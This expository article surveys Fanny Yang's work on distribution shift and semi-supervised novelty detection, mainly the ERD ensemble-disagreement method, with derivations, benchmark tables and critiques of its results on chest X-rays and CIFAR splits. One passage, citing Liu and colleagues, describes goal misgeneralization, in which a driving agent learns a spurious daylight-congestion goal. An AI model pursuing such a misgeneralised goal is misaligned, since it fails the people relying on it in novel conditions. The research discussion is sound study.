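# Fanny Yang's work on distribution shift and novelty detection

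## Why trained models fail on unfamiliar data, and what it means to detect it

Machine-learning models are trained on a sample of data, and the usual guarantees about their accuracy hold only while new data come from the same distribution as that sample. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. A shift may lower a model's accuracy by a few percentage points, or it may make the model get a whole group of inputs wrong without any sign of this in its output.

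Fanny Yang, who leads the Statistical Machine Learning group at ETH Zurich, has worked on several versions of this problem. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) introduced ERD, a method that finds inputs from unseen classes by training several models to disagree about them. She also co-wrote *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation Under Label Shifts* (2019), on changes in class proportions, and *Achievable Distributional Robustness When the Robust Risk Is Only Partially Identified* (2024), on shifts in directions absent from the training data.

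The 2022 paper opens with a hospital that has too few doctors. A classifier processes each incoming X-ray and picks a diagnosis from a fixed list. At the end of the week, a second system, the detector, searches all of that week's unlabelled images for a disease that is not on the list. Experts spend the following week examining the flagged images, while the detector keeps picking out new cases of the same condition and requesting human review for those patients. Once the experts have labelled the images, the hospital adds them to the training set and updates both systems, and the cycle starts again. Țifrea and colleagues consider the classifier's task often satisfactorily solved and set out to improve the detector.

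### Three things that can change

Let $x$ be an X-ray and $y$ the correct diagnosis. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) define distribution shift as a difference between the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ in training and that in use. This definition is broad, and the remedy depends on which part of the joint distribution changed.

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner that produces darker images. This causes covariate shift, in which the distribution of $x$ changes but the probability of $y$ given $x$ stays the same, because any given image still calls for the same diagnosis.

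Now suppose that pneumonia rises from 5% of patients to 20% in winter, but pneumonia X-rays look the same as before. This is label shift, and a classifier that learned to treat pneumonia as rare will miss too many cases. In principle, this is easy to fix by retraining with each pneumonia example weighted four times as heavily (20 divided by 5) and every other example weighted a little less. The hard part is estimating the new proportions without labels, which the 2019 paper addresses.

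Finally, a new virus causes a pneumonia that nobody has seen before. This is a novel class, one that appears in use but had no examples in the labelled training set. Formally it looks like an extreme case of label shift, in which a class's proportion rises from zero. But reweighting can't correct for it, because the weight for the new class would require dividing by zero and none of the old X-rays show the disease, so somebody has to find cases of it first.

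In a hospital, all three can happen in the same month, and you can't tell from an alarm which one triggered it. A detector built for new diseases may well go off because of the scanner.

Liu and colleagues connect these shifts to AI safety in two ways. Some methods for handling a particular shift also serve a safety goal, and some shifts and safety problems formally reduce to each other, so methods for one can be applied to the other. One connection is to goal misgeneralization, where a system learns a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In their example, a driving agent trained where traffic jams occur only by day may learn to associate congestion with daylight and then fail in a jam at night.

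### Why the classifier gives no warning

A standard classifier computes one number $z_k$ for each diagnosis on its list and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The probabilities over the list add up to one. If the correct diagnosis is missing from the list, the classifier will still give one of the listed diagnoses, which will be wrong.

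Models often give one diagnosis a high probability even when the correct one is not on their list, so low confidence can't be relied on to flag such images. The softmax only compares the listed diagnoses with each other. With two diagnoses, a gap of 2 between their scores gives the higher-scoring one a confidence of 0.88, and a gap of 6 gives it 0.998. Ordinary training does nothing to keep that gap small on images unlike any in the training set. An X-ray of the new viral pneumonia may show cloudy patches that resemble bacterial pneumonia far more than a broken rib or a healthy chest, so a confidence of 0.99 in bacterial pneumonia is reasonable when viral pneumonia is not among the options.

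Bayesian methods estimate a model's uncertainty more carefully by measuring how much the predictions of plausible models differ. Țifrea and colleagues note that these estimates also tend to be inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs. Another approach is to learn the distribution of $x$ itself and flag improbable inputs, but this is notoriously difficult for data with as many dimensions as an image.

Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A holiday photograph that ends up in the X-ray folder is far OOD because it plainly differs from everything in the training set. The new pneumonia is near OOD because it appears in a frontal chest X-ray like all the others and differs only in small details. Most methods detect the photograph, but detecting the pneumonia would be more useful to a hospital.

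Novelty detection, as Țifrea and colleagues use the term, also differs from anomaly detection, which deals with rare, isolated outliers, such as a single X-ray with a coin in the patient's stomach. A contagious disease, by contrast, infects several people in the same area, so several X-rays with the same signs appear in the same weekly batch. A detector that judges each image alone cannot use this repetition as evidence.

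### What the detector is allowed to see

Published methods differ a great deal in the data they require, and comparing their scores means little without knowing what data each one needs. The least demanding methods use only ID data. They learn what known cases look like and flag cases that differ. A hospital can always do that, but Țifrea and colleagues found that such methods perform poorly on near OOD data.

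Other methods train with a substitute set of outliers. Outlier Exposure and Deep Prior Networks, for example, use TinyImages, a large collection of small pictures. This helps if the substitutes resemble the outliers that appear later, but nobody knows which images would resemble an undiscovered disease. Large models pretrained on ImageNet21k, a huge set of labelled photographs, have a similar weakness. They detect near OOD inputs well when the task involves the kinds of objects found in ImageNet, but in the experiments of Țifrea and colleagues they did badly on X-rays of unknown diseases, unseen types of clothing and unseen digits.

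Some methods use labelled examples of the OOD data they are supposed to detect, either for training or only to choose settings. Choosing settings this way is the same mistake as training on the examples, on a smaller scale, because the settings that work best against one particular disease contain information about that disease. A hospital with labelled X-rays of the new pneumonia would already have discovered it, and could add a class to the classifier instead of using a detector. Scores obtained this way therefore measure performance in a situation that does not come up in practice.

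Semi-supervised novelty detection (SSND) sits between these. The detector gets the labelled ID data plus an unlabelled batch that mixes ID and novel inputs. In the hospital, this batch is the week's X-rays, so no extra data collection is needed. But the detector can't learn from the batch until it fills up, which rules out real-time alarms.

### Measuring a detector

A detector is a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the input is ID. It computes a score for the input, and if the score exceeds a threshold, it rejects the null hypothesis and flags the input as OOD. A flagged ID input is a false positive, and a flagged OOD input is a true positive. Lowering the threshold produces more of both.

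Since every threshold gives a different trade-off, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose five ID X-rays score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and four OOD X-rays score 0.25, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. The OOD X-ray scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible OOD-ID pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85.

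TNR@95 is a harsher measure than AUROC because a few OOD inputs with low scores lower it much more. It is the share of ID inputs left unflagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. With only four OOD images, catching 95% means catching all four, so the threshold must be just below 0.25. Three of the five ID images score below that, so TNR@95 is 0.60. If the lowest OOD score had been 0.08, AUROC would have dropped to 0.75 and TNR@95 to 0.20.

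Neither number depends on how common the new disease is, which makes both easy to misread. If the hospital takes 2,000 X-rays in a week and 20 of them show the new disease, a detector with a TNR@95 of 0.60 catches 19 of the 20 cases but also sends the experts 792 ordinary X-rays. Finding the 95% threshold also requires the scores of the OOD inputs, which the hospital does not have. Țifrea and colleagues point out that the hospital can instead fix the false positive rate, using ID images held back from training.

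By both measures, detection can be much worse on near OOD data than on far OOD data. Țifrea and colleagues considered the Gram method the best on the usual benchmarks among methods that use only ID data. It checks whether correlations between a network's internal features stay within their usual range. With CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes) as ID data and SVHN (photographed house numbers) as OOD data, it reached an AUROC of 1.00 and a TNR@95 of 0.98. With five of the CIFAR10 classes as ID data and the other five as novel classes, it fell to 0.67 and 0.15, which means it would have to flag 85% of the ordinary images to catch 95% of the novel ones.

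### What an unlabelled batch is worth

More than a decade before ERD, statisticians had worked out why the unlabelled batch should help. Scott and Blanchard (2009) gave the first version of the argument in *Novelty detection*, and Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) developed it in full in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*. They showed that SSND reduces to the ordinary classification problem of telling the labelled ID sample from the unlabelled batch.

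This sounds wrong at first, because most of the batch is ID too. The derivation takes one line. Let $h_0$ be the density of ID inputs, $h_1$ the density of novel inputs, and $\pi$ the share of novel inputs in the batch. The batch then has density $h_X = (1-\pi)h_0 + \pi h_1$. Dividing by $h_0$ gives

$$\frac{h_X(x)}{h_0(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)}.$$

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result on hypothesis tests, flagging the inputs with the largest $h_1/h_0$ misses the fewest novelties at a given false positive rate. Estimating that ratio requires labelled novelties, but the ratio on the left can be estimated from the two samples at hand, and it ranks all inputs in the same order as long as $\pi$ is above zero. So the best test for "labelled or unlabelled" is also the best test for "known or novel", whatever the novelties look like, and the hospital does not need to know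 $\pi$.

Suppose 2% of known patients have X-rays with a certain kind of cloudy patch, a tenth of this week's patients have the new disease, and half of those show the same patch. A single such X-ray would not stand out, but the patch would appear in 6.8% of the week's images (0.9 × 2% plus 0.1 × 50%), which is 3.4 times its usual share. The older approach of flagging inputs where the ID density is low would do poorly here. Blanchard and colleagues showed that it is optimal only if novelties are spread evenly over the region that ID data occupy, and there is no reason to expect that of X-rays from one particular disease.

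They also bounded the effect of an imperfect classifier. If, at the permitted false positive rate, its error in recognizing batch images exceeds the best possible by $\epsilon$, its rate of missed novelties exceeds the best possible by at most $\epsilon/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of the batch that is novel. When half the batch is novel, the excess at most doubles. When one image in a hundred is novel, an excess of 0.002 can grow to 0.2, which means missing an additional one in five novel images. SSND can still work for rare outliers, but it needs a much larger batch.

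The argument assumes that the ID part of the batch has the same distribution as the labelled sample. A new scanner violates this assumption. So does the winter rise in pneumonia, because ordinary pneumonia is then over-represented in the batch and the classifier will flag it as novel.

Neural networks pose a more basic difficulty. Blanchard and colleagues' finite-sample guarantees cover families of classifiers with limited capacity, and the bounds get weaker as capacity grows. A large network can memorize which images came from the labelled set and which from the batch. It then gives a high score to every image in the batch, including those of patients with a familiar disease, so the scores no longer give the ratio that was supposed to reveal the novelties. Țifrea and colleagues report that the existing SSND methods all failed to detect novel classes when combined with such complex models.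 The batch contains the information needed to detect novelties, and the practical problem is to stop the network from also fitting everything else in it.

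## How ERD makes models disagree only about new classes

ERD (Ensembles with Regularized Disagreement) makes several copies of a trained classifier and trains each to assign the whole unlabelled batch to one known class, using a different class for each copy. The assigned label is wrong for most of the batch. A copy learns the wrong label quickly on inputs from a new class, but much more slowly on familiar inputs, because the labelled data contradict it there. If training stops after the copies learn the wrong labels for the new class but before they learn them for familiar inputs, they disagree only about the new class.

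Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang first described the method in a 2020 preprint, *Learn what you can't learn*, under the name RETO. They mostly tested it on the same inputs it had trained on, and wanted it to find corrupted pictures of known objects as well as new classes. In 2021 they renamed it ERD and concentrated on new classes, since a classifier may still be right about a slightly blurred picture. They presented two papers at workshops of ICML, a machine-learning conference. *Novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2021) covered the general method, and *Novel disease detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2021) focused on medical images. The 2022 paper presented ERD as a method for semi-supervised novelty detection. In the later papers, the standard version of ERD starts from an existing classifier, which takes less computation. The preprint's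 more accurate version, which trains every network from random weights, was renamed ERD++.

### The two algorithms

One of the paper's tests splits CIFAR10's ten classes in half. Airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer are the known classes, and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks are the novel ones. The labelled training set has 20,000 photographs, 4,000 from each known class. Another 5,000 labelled photographs of known classes form the validation set, used to check accuracy during training. The unlabelled batch has 5,000 photographs, half of them from novel classes.

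The first algorithm builds the ensemble, a group of models whose outputs the second algorithm will compare:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled set in the usual way.
2. Choose a known class $c$, say "airplane", and give that label to every photograph in the batch.
3. Copy the classifier and continue training the copy on the labelled set and the relabelled batch together.
4. Keep the version of the copy from the epoch (one pass through the training data) at which validation accuracy peaked.
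5. Return to step 2 with a class not yet used, until there are $K$ models.

The second algorithm computes a disagreement score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

If a single model outputs "airplane" for a horse, its output doesn't distinguish that horse from a real airplane. A second model, trained with "deer" as the false label, outputs "deer" for the horse and "airplane" for the airplane.

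The choice of false labels has little effect on detection. Țifrea and colleagues repeated the procedure with different sets of labels for ensembles of two, three and four models, and the standard deviation of the AUROC was at most 0.01. But each model needs a different label, so an ensemble can't have more models than there are known classes. In the medical benchmark the training labels were only "healthy" and "unhealthy", which limited ERD to two models. Țifrea and colleagues suggest that separate labels for the known diseases could improve detection.

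In most of their image experiments, Țifrea and colleagues trained five copies of ResNet20, a small 20-layer image network, for ten more epochs each. The copies don't depend on each other, so they can train in parallel, which took about six minutes on 2017-era graphics cards. The researchers chose the learning rate and similar settings based only on accuracy on known classes, so the procedure used no labelled examples of new classes.

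The finished ensemble works on both the batch itself and new inputs, with an average AUROC of 0.95 in each case over seven pairs of data sets. A hospital could therefore check new patients for the same disease without retraining the models.

### Too little disagreement and too much

Researchers usually build an ensemble by training several networks on the same labelled data from different random starting weights. These networks often end up very similar. If they all output "deer" for a horse, their disagreement is zero and the detector misses the horse.

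Some earlier methods used an unlabelled batch to make models disagree. One of them, Maximum Classifier Discrepancy (MCD), trains two classifiers together to disagree on the batch while staying accurate on the labelled set. On the CIFAR10 split, Țifrea and colleagues found that MCD's classifiers still disagreed too little on novel photographs to separate them from known ones, even though the researchers had used labelled novelties to choose when to stop training.

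Too much disagreement is just as bad. When $c$ is "airplane", the batch contains 500 correctly labeled airplanes, 2,000 mislabeled cars, birds, cats and deer, and 2,500 photographs from new classes. A large network trained for long enough will output "airplane" for all 5,000, and a copy trained with "deer" will output "deer" for all of them. The two then disagree as much about cats, a known class, as about horses, a new one, so the detector flags the entire batch.

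ERD therefore needs a model that has learned the label $c$ on the novel photographs but still gives the correct class for those 2,000. The regularization in ERD's name is meant to produce such a model. In principle, any limit on the network's complexity could do this, such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights. But finding the right strength of weight decay takes many training runs, while finding a good stopping time takes only one.

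### Why the false label takes longer on familiar inputs

The labelled set has 4,000 deer, and the batch adds 500 deer with the label "airplane". Most weight changes that raise the airplane probability for one deer also raise it for the others. At each training step, the 4,000 correct labels outweigh the 500 wrong ones. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to learn what distinguishes those 500 photographs from all other deer. The labelled set contains no horses, so no correct horse labels counteract the "airplane" label on the horses in the batch.

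ERD borrows the mathematics of this from work on label noise, meaning errors in training labels. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, studied networks with enough capacity to memorize any set of labels. Near its starting weights, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, one row per training input. With squared loss and step size $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the vector of errors $e$ to approximately

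$$e' = (I - \eta JJ^\top)\,e.$$

Suppose the gradients for 100 photographs of deer each have length 1, and any two have an inner product of 0.99. Then $JJ^\top$ has an eigenvalue of 99.01 for the direction in which all 100 outputs change by the same amount, and 0.01 for directions in which some outputs rise and others fall by the same total. Errors common to the whole group therefore shrink about 9,900 times faster than differences within it. The network learns the group's average label, which is mostly "deer", long before it learns the exceptions.

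Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in real photographs. When they computed $J$ for 10,000 photographs of airplanes and cars, only 10 to 20 of its singular values were more than a tenth of the largest, so a few directions accounted for most of the fast learning. They also showed that a network can't give different labels to two inputs a small distance $\epsilon$ apart unless its weights move far from where they started. The distance they must move grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$.

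In another experiment, they replaced half the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random ones. When they stopped training early, the network still gave the correct digit for nearly all the training images, including those with wrong labels. After 200 epochs, the same kind of network had fitted almost all the wrong labels. This only partly supports ERD, because random labels pull the network in many directions and partly cancel out, while every wrong label in an ERD batch pulls it towards the same class.

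The validation set shows when to stop training. Once a copy begins to output "airplane" for the deer in the batch, it does the same for some deer in the validation set, and validation accuracy drops. In a test with house numbers, where 0 to 4 were known and 5 to 9 were novel, validation accuracy dropped after seven epochs. By then the copy had learned the false label on the novel digits.

The gap is narrower when novel inputs resemble known ones. Horses look like deer, so the labelled deer also slow the copy's learning of "airplane" on horses. On the CIFAR10 split, validation accuracy began to fall at around the eighth epoch, before the copy had learned the false label on all the novel photographs, so ERD misses some of them. The validation set contains only known classes, so it can show when training has gone on too long but not whether the copy has learned the false label on the novel photographs.

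### Measuring the disagreement

ERD measures the difference between two models' class probabilities by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Writing $f_i(x)$ for the output of model $i$, the disagreement score is the average over all pairs of models:

$$D(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f_i(x) - f_j(x) \rVert_1 .$$

Here each pair counts once, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The formula in the paper counts each pair twice, so the scores in its plots go up to 2. Both versions rank inputs in the same order.

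If three models output (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for a horse, the first two differ by 0.7 in the first class, 0.7 in the second and 0 in the third. Half the sum of these differences is 0.7. The other two pairs give the same result, so the score is 0.7.

Earlier work on ensembles usually averaged the outputs and then computed the entropy of the average, $-\sum_k \bar f_k \ln \bar f_k$, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. This score doesn't distinguish models that are confident in different classes from models that are all unsure in the same way, as with a blurred photograph of a known object. The table compares the two scores.

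| Input | Outputs of the three models | Disagreement score | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.7 | 1.10 |
| Known and clear | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), (0.8, 0.05, 0.15) | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Known but ambiguous | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) from all three | 0 | 1.10 |

The disagreement score separates the ambiguous photograph from the novel one. Entropy is about equally high for both, so an entropy threshold low enough to flag the novel one would also flag the ambiguous one.

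Țifrea and colleagues compared the scores on six pairs of data sets. For ERD ensembles, the average AUROC was 0.94 with the disagreement score and 0.77 with entropy. For ordinary ensembles, it was 0.86 with disagreement and 0.87 with entropy. As expected, the disagreement score has no advantage there, because the models hardly differ.

The gap between entropy and disagreement varied widely across datasets. The two scores tied on the two hardest splits with five known classes, CIFAR10 and the house numbers. Most of the average gap came from CIFAR100, which has photographs of 100 classes. With all 100 as known classes and house numbers as novel inputs, entropy gave an AUROC of 0.36, which is worse than chance, and disagreement gave 1.00.

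The number of classes probably explains this. If five models are each certain of a different class, their average prediction gives each of those classes probability 0.2 and has entropy $\ln 5 = 1.61$. With five known classes, this is the maximum, so novel inputs still score highest. With 100 classes, the maximum is $\ln 100 = 4.61$, and an ordinary photograph that all the models are unsure about can easily exceed 1.61. The disagreement score is therefore most useful when there are many more classes than models.

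### What the theorem guarantees

Țifrea and colleagues also prove that a good stopping time exists under certain conditions. Their proposition is about the training data for one copy, meaning the labelled set plus the batch with its false label $c$. It assumes the following:

- The data form $M$ clusters of roughly equal size. Every input lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of its cluster's centre, and clusters with different labels have centres at least $2\epsilon$ apart.
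- In each cluster, at most a share $\rho$ of the inputs have a wrong label. Novel inputs occur only in clusters whose label is $c$.
- The network has a single hidden layer, which must be very wide. Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent on the squared error.

The share of wrong labels has to satisfy

$$\rho \le \frac{\delta}{8}, \qquad \delta \le \frac{2}{|\mathcal{Y}| - 1},$$

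where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of known classes. The distance $\epsilon$ must also be small, at most a constant times $\delta\lambda^2/M^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how easily the network can tell the cluster centres apart.

Under these conditions, with high probability, the network at some point in training assigns the correct class to every known input and $c$ to every novel one. This also holds for new inputs close to the same cluster centres, so the ensemble can be used on inputs outside the batch.

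Nearly all of the proof comes from Li and colleagues, who had shown that a network learns the majority label of each cluster if training stops early. Țifrea and colleagues add that the false label is an error only on inputs from known classes. A cluster of horses all labeled "airplane" contains no label noise, since its labels agree. The wrong labels on deer and cats are noise, and by the earlier theorem the network will ignore them at first.

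Strictly, the guarantee covers ERD++ but not ERD, because ERD starts from a trained classifier instead of random weights. Țifrea and colleagues argue that the intuition carries over to ERD. The guarantee also assumes tight clusters, which is far from true of photographs, since two pictures of deer can differ in almost every pixel.

The paper does not check whether its experiments satisfy the limit on wrong labels, but the sizes of its data sets allow a rough calculation. In the CIFAR10 split, each known class other than $c$ has 4,000 photographs with the right label and about 500 with the wrong one, so about 11% (500/4,500) are wrong. With five classes, $\delta$ is at most 1/2, so the theorem allows at most 1/16, or about 6%. Dividing a class into smaller clusters would not meet the limit, because at least one cluster would still have 11% or more wrong labels.

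So the proposition doesn't cover this experiment. ERD still detects novel classes well there, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Li and colleagues also exceeded the limit in a simulation. They used two clusters with labels 0 and 1, for which the theorem allows 12.5% wrong labels, and flipped about 15% of the labels. The network still classified well early in training.

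The limit is probably so strict because the original theorem represents classes as numbers on a single scale. Li and colleagues give the network one output and assign each class a number between −1 and 1, so ten evenly spaced classes are 2/9 apart. If a cluster's correct label is 1 but a ninth of its labels are −1, the average label is 7/9, which is the neighbouring class's number. ERD's networks have a separate output for each class, so the average label in the same cluster would be 8/9 for the correct class and 1/9 for $c$. Țifrea and colleagues restate the theorem with a separate label component for each class but keep the old limit. With all ten CIFAR10 classes known, a ninth of the labels in each class other than $c$ were wrong, four times what the theorem allows, and ERD still separated the photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 1.00.

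Meeting the limit doesn't make detection better either. Țifrea and colleagues repeated the CIFAR10 split with a batch of only 500 known and 500 novel photographs. This left about 100 wrong labels per class, or 2.4%, well within the limit, but the AUROC fell to 0.87, from 0.91 with the larger batch. A smaller batch also has fewer novel photographs from which the copies can learn to disagree.

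## How well ERD detects new classes, and where it fails

In their main tests, Țifrea and colleagues split each data set's classes in half and treated one half as novel. Besides the CIFAR10 split, they used CIFAR100 with 50 known and 50 novel classes, and the house numbers with digits 0 to 4 known. Images from novel classes made up half of every unlabelled batch and half of the fresh images used to measure detection. Each ERD ensemble had three ResNet20 networks, while the ordinary ensembles had five networks. Most other methods used the far larger WideResNet-28-10.

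| Method | Data beyond the labelled ID set | House numbers | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERD | Unlabelled batch | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Binary classifier | Unlabelled batch | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| nnPU | Batch and its true share of novelties | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| MCD | Batch and labelled novelties for tuning | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Outlier Exposure | Substitute outliers | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
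| Ordinary ensemble | None | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The numbers are AUROCs. ERD scored highest on both CIFAR splits. On the house numbers it finished just behind nnPU, a method for distinguishing one labelled group from an unlabelled mixture. But nnPU must be given the share of the batch that is novel, which a hospital would not know. Even with that information, it scored barely above chance on CIFAR100.

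The binary classifier is the researchers' own baseline. It learns to tell labelled images from batch images, with early stopping, so it applies Blanchard and colleagues' reduction almost literally. It achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on far OOD data but did much worse on CIFAR100. Țifrea and colleagues suggest this is because such methods tend to represent known and novel images similarly when the known data cover many different classes. ERD uses the same images but also the class labels, which raised the AUROC on CIFAR100 by 0.15.

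ERD's TNR@95 was 0.73 on the house numbers, 0.57 on CIFAR10 and 0.41 on CIFAR100. At the CIFAR10 rate, a hospital with 20 cases of a new disease among 2,000 X-rays would have to review about 850 ordinary images to find 19 of the 20 cases, which is a lot of work if it is short of doctors. ERD++, which uses more computation to train five models from scratch, raised TNR@95 on CIFAR10 to 0.79.

### An independent test

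Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) compared ERD with their own method, DCM, in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*. ERD again detected far OOD data almost perfectly, but its AUROC on the near OOD splits was 0.79 for CIFAR10 and 0.71 for CIFAR100, each about 0.10 below the original figure.

They used a different network, ResNet-18, and their own unlabelled batch, which may explain part of the drop. The comparison with a single ordinary classifier is more informative because it comes from the same experiment. Simply flagging inputs to which that classifier gave low confidence scored 0.76 on CIFAR10 and 0.75 on CIFAR100. ERD did slightly better than this on CIFAR10 and worse on CIFAR100. In the original paper, its lead over ordinary ensembles on CIFAR100 was only 0.03, and that lead doesn't seem reliable.

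DCM cites ERD and relies on the same tug-of-war between labelled and unlabelled data, but with one model. It trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on the whole batch. For novel inputs, nothing opposes this. For known inputs, the labelled data pull towards the correct class, and the best compromise is

$$p_\lambda = \frac{p + \lambda/C}{1+\lambda},$$

where $p$ is the true distribution over the $C$ classes and $\lambda$ is the weight of the push towards equal probabilities. With five classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the ideal confidence is 0.73 on a clear photograph of a known class and 0.20 on a novel one. DCM scored 0.81 on CIFAR10 and 0.74 on CIFAR100 with a third of ERD's computation. It did lower the classifier's own accuracy on the known CIFAR100 classes from 78% to 72%. ERD avoids this cost because its copies only detect novelties and the original classifier goes on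 making the diagnoses.

### Large pretrained models

One competitor, a vision transformer (ViT), beat ERD on photographs. A ViT processes an image as a sequence of patches. Țifrea and colleagues took one pretrained on ImageNet21k and fine-tuned it on the known classes, without giving it an unlabelled batch. The table compares its AUROC with that of larger ERD ensembles, which had five models where the number of classes allowed it.

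| Known data | Data to detect | ViT | ERD | ERD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, half the classes | Other half | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR100, half the classes | Other half | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| House numbers, 0 to 4 | 5 to 9 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Clothing, half the types | Other half | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| NIH chest X-rays | Another X-ray collection (PC) | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| NIH chest X-rays | Unseen conditions | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
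| PC chest X-rays | Corrupted images | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PC chest X-rays | Unseen conditions | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Retinal photographs | Another retinal collection | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Țifrea and colleagues conjecture that the ViT did well on the CIFAR splits because ImageNet21k contains the CIFAR classes, including the novel ones, so the network had already learned features that distinguish them. X-rays resemble nothing in ImageNet21k, so the ViT would map them all to the same small region of its feature space, where healthy and diseased patients look alike. A larger ViT and four times as much fine-tuning didn't help, and the researchers had even picked the best of three scoring rules for the ViT after seeing the results.

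Newer evidence supports their conclusion but complicates the explanation. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested pretrained models up to the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from internet-scale image data. For near OOD detection, they tried to distinguish images of ImageNet's classes from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other things. They gave themselves an unfair advantage by training a linear classifier on the features of labelled examples from both sets. Even with DINOv2's features, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score. The best real detection method, which sees no OOD examples, did worse.

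These are everyday photographs, so unfamiliar subject matter can't be the whole problem. Much of the remaining gap closed when the researchers kept only the features most useful for the particular OOD set. A pretrained model may therefore contain the right features but lack information about which ones matter for a given OOD set. An unlabelled batch can supply that information, so pretraining and SSND are better seen as complements. ERD++ already combined them on the medical images by starting from ImageNet weights.

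DINOv2 dates from 2023, and current models may have narrowed the gap on photographs. For X-rays, the evidence against pretraining comes from the 2022 experiments, whose main ViT had only 22 million parameters.

### New diseases

Țifrea and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.91 for ERD on a published medical benchmark, against 0.85 for the best earlier method. The average covers three tasks, and only one of them, detecting diseases absent from the training set, is the hospital's problem. The other two are detecting images from a completely different domain and detecting corrupted images.

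The table above shows how widely the results behind such an average can vary. ERD did well when the OOD images were corrupted or came from another collection, where differences in equipment and processing could make them easier to detect. When known and unseen conditions came from the same collection, its AUROC was 0.77 on the PC X-rays and 0.46 on the NIH X-rays, the latter slightly worse than guessing. The TNR@95 values were 0.17 for PC and 0.04 for NIH, which means that a hospital would have to flag 96% of its ordinary X-rays to catch 95% of the unseen conditions in the NIH set.

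All the methods in the benchmark did far worse on new diseases than on the three tasks together, and ERD still had the best average. Detecting new diseases is the task that the paper uses to motivate ERD, and it is also where ERD did worst. In the NIH set, the ViT and ERD++ were also close to chance, so the difficulty isn't specific to ERD. Some of the conditions may be barely visible to these networks, and the coarse "healthy" and "unhealthy" labels probably made the task harder.

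### What the batch has to contain

ERD needs several examples of a novel class in the batch, because the copies have to learn the false label from them. Țifrea and colleagues varied the share of novel images and found that detection remained effective over a broad range, but they advise against using ERD to detect isolated outliers.

The size of the batch matters less than one might expect. The batch of 1,000 images that lowered AUROC on CIFAR10 to 0.87 lowered it on CIFAR100 only from 0.82 to 0.79, though this leaves almost no advantage over an ordinary ensemble. (For the full CIFAR10 batch, the paper gives 0.91 in some tables and 0.93 in others.)

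ERD also can't detect a new disease in real time. A trained ensemble can check new patients, but it has only learned to disagree about novelties like those already in the batch. To test how far this disagreement extends, Țifrea and colleagues trained on clean photographs and corrupted the novel test images, for example with noise or blur. On CIFAR10, average AUROC was 0.93 for mild corruptions and 0.91 for severe ones.

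This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only the novel test images were corrupted, so a method could detect them from the corruption alone. Ordinary ensembles, which do not use an unlabeled batch, improved from 0.80 to 0.85 when the corruption was severe. Blurring an image also doesn't change its class, so the experiment doesn't show how well ERD would detect a second new disease that looks nothing like the first.

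Li, Lu and colleagues tried something closer to that case with a different method. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, plus an extra "OOD" class of cups and skyscrapers. It recognized bottles and cans as OOD because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

More varied novelties in the batch give better coverage. In *LoD*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a batch that mixed CIFAR10 photographs with 25,000 random images, and tested it on house numbers, textures and scenes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, it missed 5.7% of the novel ones, compared with 0.5% when the batch contained the same kind of novelty as the test. But those test images are all far OOD, and a week of X-rays with one new disease is more like the cups and skyscrapers. The hospital would also have to retrain the ensemble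 every week, as the original scenario assumes, so a disease that first appears on Monday may go unnoticed until the following weekend.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A classifier always mislabels inputs from a novel class, because the correct label isn't among its options. Under covariate shift, it may still be right about an unfamiliar input, such as an X-ray of ordinary pneumonia that is darker than the ones it was trained on. Țifrea and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that in practice one may not want to flag every shifted input.

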